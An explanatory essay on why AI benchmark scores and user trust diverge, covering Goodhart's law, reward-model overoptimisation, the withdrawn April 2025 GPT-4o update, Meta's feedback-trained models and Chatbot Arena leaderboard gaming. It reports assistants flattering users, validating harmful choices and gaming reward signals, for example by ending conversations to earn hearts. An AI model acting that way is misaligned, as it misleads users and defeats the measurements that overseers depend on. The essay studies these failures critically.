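# Why benchmark scores and user trust diverge, and the case for trust-weighted evaluation of AI assistants

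## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the meaning of trust

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. People use assistants to draft letters, fix code and decide whether to see a doctor about a rash. Developers want to know whether a new version is better than the last one, and buyers want to know which product to choose. Both groups care roughly about how much good an assistant does for its users, but they can't easily observe this, so they rely heavily on benchmarks.

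A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, programming problems checked by software, or open questions that people or another AI model mark against a reference answer. The usual score is an average, so a model that gets 820 of 1,000 questions right scores 82%. This average doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong answers. Two models can both score 82% even if one answers "I don't know" to the questions it misses and the other gives a plausible but false answer each time. A score of 82% on 1,000 questions also has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points from sampling, so a one-point lead may be due to chance.

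Scores then influence how developers build the assistants. Much of modern training pushes the model to raise a number called the reward, and for many tasks this number comes from the same kind of automatic marking that benchmarks use. Even a developer who keeps a benchmark's own questions out of the training data may train the model on similar ones. Teams also train many candidate versions and use scores to decide which to keep and which to release. Launch announcements usually compare the new version's scores with those of competitors, which gives the company a reason to care about the scores for their own sake.

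A benchmark score is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Psychologists who design tests use the term criterion validity for how well a score predicts the outcome people care about outside the test, such as how well exam marks predict job performance. Criterion validity can fall because people have started to use the score, so establishing it once is not enough.

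### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A central bank might notice that some measure of the money supply moves with inflation, start to set policy by it, and find that the two no longer move together. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities. This wording is probably too strong, since many targets remain somewhat informative and Goodhart wrote only of a tendency.

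*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

Regressional Goodhart is the one form of Goodhart's law that nobody can avoid. A test score is true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score also tends to favour lucky errors. A company that tests forty versions of an assistant and releases the top scorer should expect it to do somewhat worse in use than its score suggested. How much worse depends on the size of the errors. If quality and error both follow bell curves of equal width, a version that scores ten points above the average on the test will, on average, be only five points above it in quality, which is still better than the company could expect from choosing a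 version at random.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary answers, the more detailed ones may well be more helpful, but heavy training towards detail produces an assistant that pads every reply. Causal Goodhart arises when somebody intervenes in a way that breaks that link. An assistant that has practised on a benchmark's published questions will get them right but may be no better at anything else. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a developer who knows which leaderboard customers read can tune a special version for it.

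The mechanisms often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, but they need different fixes. A longer test reduces noise but does not address models tuned specially for it. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but does not help if the marking rule favours padding. Replacing the questions with users' opinions does not help if those opinions have weaknesses too, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that users liked but the company withdrew.

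### Scoring only part of the job

An accurate measure can also do harm when it covers only some of what matters. Economists worked this out for employees well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer (the principal) who wants several things from a worker (the agent) but can measure only some of them. Their leading example was the American dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Some teachers cheated. In 1989, a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a ninth-grade teacher who had given her geography classes answers to the statewide tests.

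In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides limited attention among tasks. A bonus makes the worker try harder but pulls attention towards whatever earns the bonus. The best bonus for a measured task is therefore based on the value of a little more effort on that task, minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. It is smaller still if measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, and it can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care. They assume that the job is worthless without some care, and that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat wage. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all of the builder's attention to punctuality, leaving the homeowner with nothing of value. Under a flat wage, the builder has no reason to prefer one split of attention over another and is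 willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. The flat wage is therefore best, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying a reward for an AI system as closely related to the principal-agent problem. The flat-wage remedy transfers badly to assistants, because training by reward requires a number to increase. The condition that the tasks must compete for effort does transfer. If effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding the measured task gets stronger.

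Most benchmarks score accuracy, and the usual marking rule makes it compete with candour, meaning that the assistant tells users when an answer is doubtful. The rule gives zero both for a wrong answer and for an abstention, where the assistant declines to answer or admits that it does not know. A guess is therefore never worse than an abstention, and it is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Some newer tests, including AA-Omniscience, count wrong answers against a model for this reason. Without this conflict, accuracy and candour might support each other, since a model that knows more may also be better at recognising what it doesn't know. Under the older rule, however, it matters how far training goes.

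*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that raises its objective as far as it can, when that objective includes only some of the attributes people value and limited resources eventually force trade-offs between them. The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute and raise the objective further, so the process would not have settled.

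This example takes its numbers from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, which uses happiness and beauty instead of accuracy and candour. Let *x* be accuracy and *y* be candour, neither below zero, and suppose users value the sum *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20, and each further unit of either quality takes twice the resources of the one before. The assistant starts with 3 of each, and only accuracy counts towards the score.

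| Stage of training | Accuracy (scored) | Candour (not scored) | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources go to accuracy | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Effort begins to leave candour | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| More effort leaves candour | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| No candour remains | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The score improves in every row, while value to users rises at first and then falls well below where it began. Anyone who watched only the score would miss that decline. The final step raises accuracy by 0.08 but lowers candour by a whole unit. An even split between accuracy and candour would have given 3.32 of each, for a value to users of 6.64.

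The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which value eventually falls without limit. Very roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must either require more resources than are available or be bad, and some attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough. They illustrate this with a content feed that has four valuable attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of them the designer scores, the overall gain eventually turns into a loss.

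Neth thinks these are the wrong conditions, and the objections seem right. If the example above starts at 2 and 2, the same process raises value from 4 to 4.25, because candour cannot fall below zero, so optimising the wrong thing is still better than doing nothing. The conditions also exclude any scale of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can obviously fail in such cases. Neth's replacement is easier to apply. If some unscored attribute is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one, then pushing the proxy to its limit must leave people worse off than they started. For an assistant, the test is whether users would swap the one they have for the most accurate one possible that never admitted doubt. They might for pub quizzes, but presumably not for questions about drug doses.

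The theorems concern the long run, and real training stops well short of it. They don't establish how soon the turn comes, so they can't show that any particular assistant has passed it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either preventing the machine from altering attributes its objective leaves out, or repeatedly revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. Neth replies that both remedies require people to measure, or at least control, the things that were difficult enough to make them use a proxy. He more modestly suggests optimising the best available proxy, monitoring whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stopping when they get worse. This requires an observer with a decent overall sense of how things are going. For AI assistants, users are the obvious observers, and the obvious thing to ask them is how far they trust the product.

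### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on an assistant, whether or not the assistant deserves it. Trustworthiness is the qualities that justify depending on the assistant. Reliance is whether users follow an answer, check it or ignore it. Any of the three can easily occur without the others, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. For example, a student with an essay due in the morning may copy an answer she doesn't trust.

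The standard treatment of trust comes from research on autopilots and factory control systems. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The most cited definition at the time went further, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Lee and See preferred "attitude" because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people act on their trust. On either definition, trust is distinct from reliance, so a questionnaire about trust and a log of what users clicked measure different things.

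The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following an assistant when it is right and not when it is wrong. People tend to rely too much on automation when they overtrust it and too little when they distrust it. Lee and See describe both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust".

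The match between trust and capability also has to be fine-grained. Lee and See call how much trust changes when capability changes "resolution", and whether trust attaches to particular functions and situations "specificity". If an assistant is excellent at translation and poor at legal citations, someone who trusts it moderately for everything has about the right amount of trust on average, but too little for translation and too much for legal citations.

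Users' trust may not follow capability closely enough to serve as a warning. Lee and See discuss an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a street address and photographs of the organisation. Other studies in their review found that early failures lower trust even after a system improves, and that people trusted a consistently synthetic voice more than a mixture of synthetic and human speech. This evidence is old and concerns websites and control rooms, so the size of these effects in chatbots is an open question, though their direction seems likely to be the same. Lee and See warned that a machine built as a conversational partner could lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and form false expectations.

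If so, trust is also a proxy, and a developer can raise it without improving the product. One way is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), who work at Google and Google DeepMind, argue that trust in an assistant is justified only if it is competent to do what it is supposed to do and aligned with the user's values and interests. They apply the same two requirements to the company behind it. They imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit her tastes, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Such an assistant could still make bookings flawlessly. An ordinary benchmark score is evidence of the assistant's competence, but it gives a user very little information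 about the assistant's alignment or the company's competence and alignment.

Some philosophers object that trust is the wrong concept for machines. They argue that relying on something means predicting its behavior from past performance, whereas trusting someone involves beliefs about their motives and commitments, which software lacks. Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems have no motives of this kind, but point out that users still experience the relationship as one of trust and can be harmed by it. Users can also trust the developer, who does have motives.

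Manzini and colleagues also argue that users can judge only by what they can see, while developers know far more about what a system optimises for and which safety checks it has had. Inflated claims in marketing and the technology press make this worse. They therefore want developers to test not only the model alone but also how people interact with assistants, through experiments, interviews and monitoring of use. They also want evidence about the company's practices and outside oversight of them.

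### Calibration and the senses of "trust-weighted"

Calibration, the agreement between the confidence an assistant expresses and how often it is correct, bears directly on whether users can rely on it appropriately. About 80% of the answers it gives as 80% certain should be right. (Lee and See use the same word for the match between a *user's* trust and a system's capability, which is different, though a well-calibrated assistant should help users achieve that match.) Calibration is not enough by itself, because an assistant that attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet users can't tell from its stated confidence which answers to check.

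Proposals to build considerations like these into scores are sometimes called trust-weighted evaluation. The term loosely covers any scoring that accounts for how far users can, or do, safely depend on an assistant, beyond its average accuracy. It has no settled definition, and people could mean at least four things by it.

Trust-weighted evaluation could mean asking users how much they trust each assistant and adjusting its score accordingly. This is easy to do, but it has every weakness of trust as a proxy. Weighting by calibration doesn't require users. The evaluator compares an assistant's stated confidence with its results, and penalizes confident errors most, hesitant errors less, and honest abstentions least.

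Weighting by consistency gives credit only for what an assistant gets right repeatedly. Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct and pass^k for the chance that all *k* are. The gap between them can be large. If an assistant is right 90% of the time on a task and its errors are independent, it will get five attempts in a row right only 59% of the time. The measure has to count correct answers, not just identical ones, because an assistant can be consistently wrong.

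Weighting by outcomes means measuring whether people who used the assistant ended up better off, for instance whether they made sounder decisions than similar people without it. This comes closest to the original goal, but it requires real users, a comparison group and often a long wait, so it is too slow and expensive to run on every candidate version, let alone during training.

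## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Users who tried it before the release had liked it. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem that the company published a week later.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. As well as complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This mattered all the more because many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On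 Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had done well on OpenAI's formal checks. The company runs offline benchmarks for maths, coding, chat, personality and other areas, and treats them "as a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". The results generally looked good. It also runs A/B tests, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it.

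The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI gave more weight to its good numbers than to this vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was more sympathetic. New models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and a company that held back every model somebody found odd would probably release very little. OpenAI also had to weigh a tester's hunch against something like hundreds of favourable measurements.

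### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

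The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward can favour flattery. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The result switches at a weight of one third. In practice, the switching point also depends on how widely each signal's scores vary, so even a small nominal weight can matter a lot.

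The closest public test of this comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, which predicts how people will judge an answer, to estimate which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, changing only the weight on this prediction and keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

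| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, so the model learned to end conversations. In one exchange, the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

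These results support, with some reservations, the idea that one reward can displace another. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and the confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, which is also a proxy. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy. They found a more cheerful tone and premature farewells, which are milder faults than fuelling someone's anger.

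### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

Moderate optimisation against an imperfect reward usually helps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out where it stops helping. Human judgements were too expensive for the precise curves they wanted, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised against the smaller ones.

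Their simplest method was best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger *n* means more optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the original model's usual behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gain in true quality follows

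*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *α* describes how fast true quality improves at first, and *β* how strongly the proxy misleads as the answers move further away. The slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*, so true quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), with a gain of *α*²/(4*β*). At twice that distance, the gain is zero. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for example, true quality peaks when picking from about 147 answers, with a gain of 1. Picking from 60,000 gives a gain of 0.66, barely more than picking from four (0.64), although the small reward model scores the chosen answers higher than those picked from smaller sets.

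Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). Larger reward models and more labels improved true quality. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, had the same effect in their experiments as stopping early.

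Later work has mostly extended these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence. More data therefore increases the achievable gain slowly. By this formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases it by only about 40%.

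These experiments leave out the possibility that labels differ from what people really want, which may have been the main problem with GPT-4o. They treat the source of the labels as the truth, so the only error is the reward model's failure to predict it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the other kind of error exists. More thumbs data would have helped OpenAI predict users' ratings, but it would not have fixed the problem if people give a thumbs-up to answers that are bad for them.

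### Do people reward agreement?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a condition under which training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse. Mild optimisation increases sycophancy if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-*n* selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This result fits OpenAI's claim that a good primary signal can limit sycophancy.

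Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, suggesting much the same. This remains a conjecture, but if it is right, it would apply to thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, which come from the person who wrote the prompt.

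*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), provides some evidence on this conjecture. The researchers graded answers in three collections of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. For the same kind of claims in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people chose the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. The conjecture would predict such a difference, though the collections differ in many other ways too.

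*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about how sycophancy affects users. The version published in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all, while the 2025 preprint of the same title reported two, with 1,604. In two of the three experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

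After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined dilemmas, the increase in feeling right was 43–62% and the drop in willingness to repair was 21–28%. In letters to the other person, 50% of those given sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

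These results have several limitations. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who became more confident may have been right to. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem but are less realistic. The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. All the participants were in the United States.

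Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is less secure than the experimental results, which come from randomised comparisons between two kinds of answer and don't depend on a human baseline. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their reply to a critical letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison, since people use assistants as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

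Users may not notice the flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and the wording of the answers probably helps hide the flattery. A news report from Stanford (2026) describes a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

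### Was the thumbs signal to blame?

OpenAI puts only part of the blame on the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other changes. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy.

An outsider can't work out how much each change contributed. Doing so properly would require training versions with and without each change, which means eight versions for just three changes, and the post-mortem includes no such comparison. The rollback doesn't separate the effects either, because it removed all the changes at once, a day after OpenAI had also altered the system prompt.

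Memory may deserve more suspicion than it got. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. In every model, the profile increased inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement when the user needed correction or challenge. The increase averaged 7.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic and the questions deliberately invited flattery, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

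The thumbs signal still looks like the most likely single cause. It was new, there is good evidence that people rate flattering answers highly, and Meta saw helpfulness fall as it put more weight on a similar reward. The signal probably contributed, but the update might have been sycophantic without it.

The role of user approval in the launch decision is much clearer. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then ran an A/B test that counted them, so a good result was likely and was weak evidence that the model had improved. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the hearts that ten earlier models received from users, so training for predicted approval should be quite effective for passing a test of approval.

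Lambert suggests the withdrawn version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI published no figures that could settle this. If Lambert is right, average usefulness may have risen while people asking for personal advice got a worse product.

### What developers measure now

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. It also said it would treat problems with behaviour, including reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was qualitative. These commitments address the failure fairly directly, though a qualitative veto only works if managers use it when the numbers are good.

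Meta has moved user ratings further from training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on the development of its conversational models, found that models that predict thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom reward a clarifying question. Meta now uses the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. This still favours answers that users approve of, but presumably less strongly.

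Sycophancy tests have also become more careful about what they count. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label whether each claim is valid before they grade the answer, so that agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count as sycophancy. On their 3,298 test messages, before any profile was added, the 14 models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, depending on the model. Models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than with those who seemed open to it (14%). The paper appeared in late 2026 but doesn't cover the newest models. The range across models suggests that sycophancy at the level of the worst models is avoidable.

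Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set of criteria rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they then trained a small Llama model once on criteria that emphasised the value and once on criteria that suppressed it. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the value was emphasised and 36.9% when it was suppressed. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones had mixed effects, so the result shows a modest risk and doesn't support a general conclusion about AI judges.

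### Approval as a measure of trust

The GPT-4o case is a problem for any trust-weighted score that relies on asking users. Short-term approval appears to have risen while the model became less trustworthy, so a score weighted by approval would probably have favoured the version that OpenAI withdrew. A more detailed questionnaire might not have helped, because when Cheng and colleagues asked separately about trust in a model's capability and trust in its integrity, sycophancy raised both.

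Stated trust can also understate an assistant's influence. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave participants identically worded replies, but told some that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery shifted their judgements about as much. Low trust scores would therefore not have shown that users were safe from bad advice.

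## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI assistants, is also based on users' approval. A vote there differs from a thumbs-up in ChatGPT because voters compare two models without knowing which ones they are. A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, and then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

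The site began in 2023 as a project of the research organisation LMSYS. It is now a company, first named LMArena and later Arena. Much of its appeal is that visitors bring their own questions, so developers can't simply memorise a fixed list, and the questions are closer to everyday use than those in a multiple-choice exam. The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), included a promise to release 100,000 votes for other researchers to study.

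### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face weaker opponents than others. The operators instead use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model *i* a positive strength *π*ᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ).

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 battles, and B to C in 60 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for both pairs, so strengths of 2.25, 1.5 and 1 fit perfectly. The method predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time (2.25/3.25), even if no one has compared the two.

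The published ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the example, A is about 70 points above B and 141 above C. A model with a 10-point lead would win only 51.4% of decisive votes, so small gaps near the top of the leaderboard are weak evidence of which answer a given person would prefer.

The prediction for A and C requires a single scale of strength. If A wins mostly on poems and C mostly on code, the result depends on what visitors ask. A rating therefore describes how often a model pleases these visitors on the mix of questions they ask.

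### The Maverick that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement, which Willison reproduced in *llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. The score came from "an experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned to do well in conversation, not the version it released.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of its battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the battles contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect", and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimised for human preference.

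According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The article also notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name.

When LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time. This is fairly strong evidence that a developer can tune a model for votes, since the two versions shared a name and a maker and came out together, though nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between them. The voters weren't necessarily wrong, because the experimental version may have been nicer to talk to. But people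 who chose Maverick because of its rank got a different version from the one that earned it.

### Picking the luckiest of 27

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Maverick was part of a wider pattern. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and others work at universities including Princeton and Stanford. They combined records of about two million battles with a sample scraped from the site between January and March 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had tested ten, and academic labs none. Developers could see each private variant's score and publish only the best one.

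This is regressional Goodhart again, and it inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good. If the noise from the limited number of votes follows a bell curve, the top scorer among 27 equal variants will score on average two standard deviations above its true level.

How many points this is worth depends on the number of votes. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a margin of error of ±10 after 4,262 votes, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points. With around a quarter as many votes, the standard deviation would be about 10 points.

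| Equal variants tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard deviations | Bonus if the noise is 5 points | Bonus if the noise is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

Ten points is a small edge in any one battle, but in the same weekly list it separated third place from seventh.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That's true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer exploits that noise by keeping the higher score.

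The operators have a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues summarise their simulation in one place as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another as about 50 points from twenty. LMArena replied that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's figure for the smaller amount of noise. It adds that the bonus shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote. For example, if a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and gets 3,000 more after release, a 10-point gain from luck falls to about 5.

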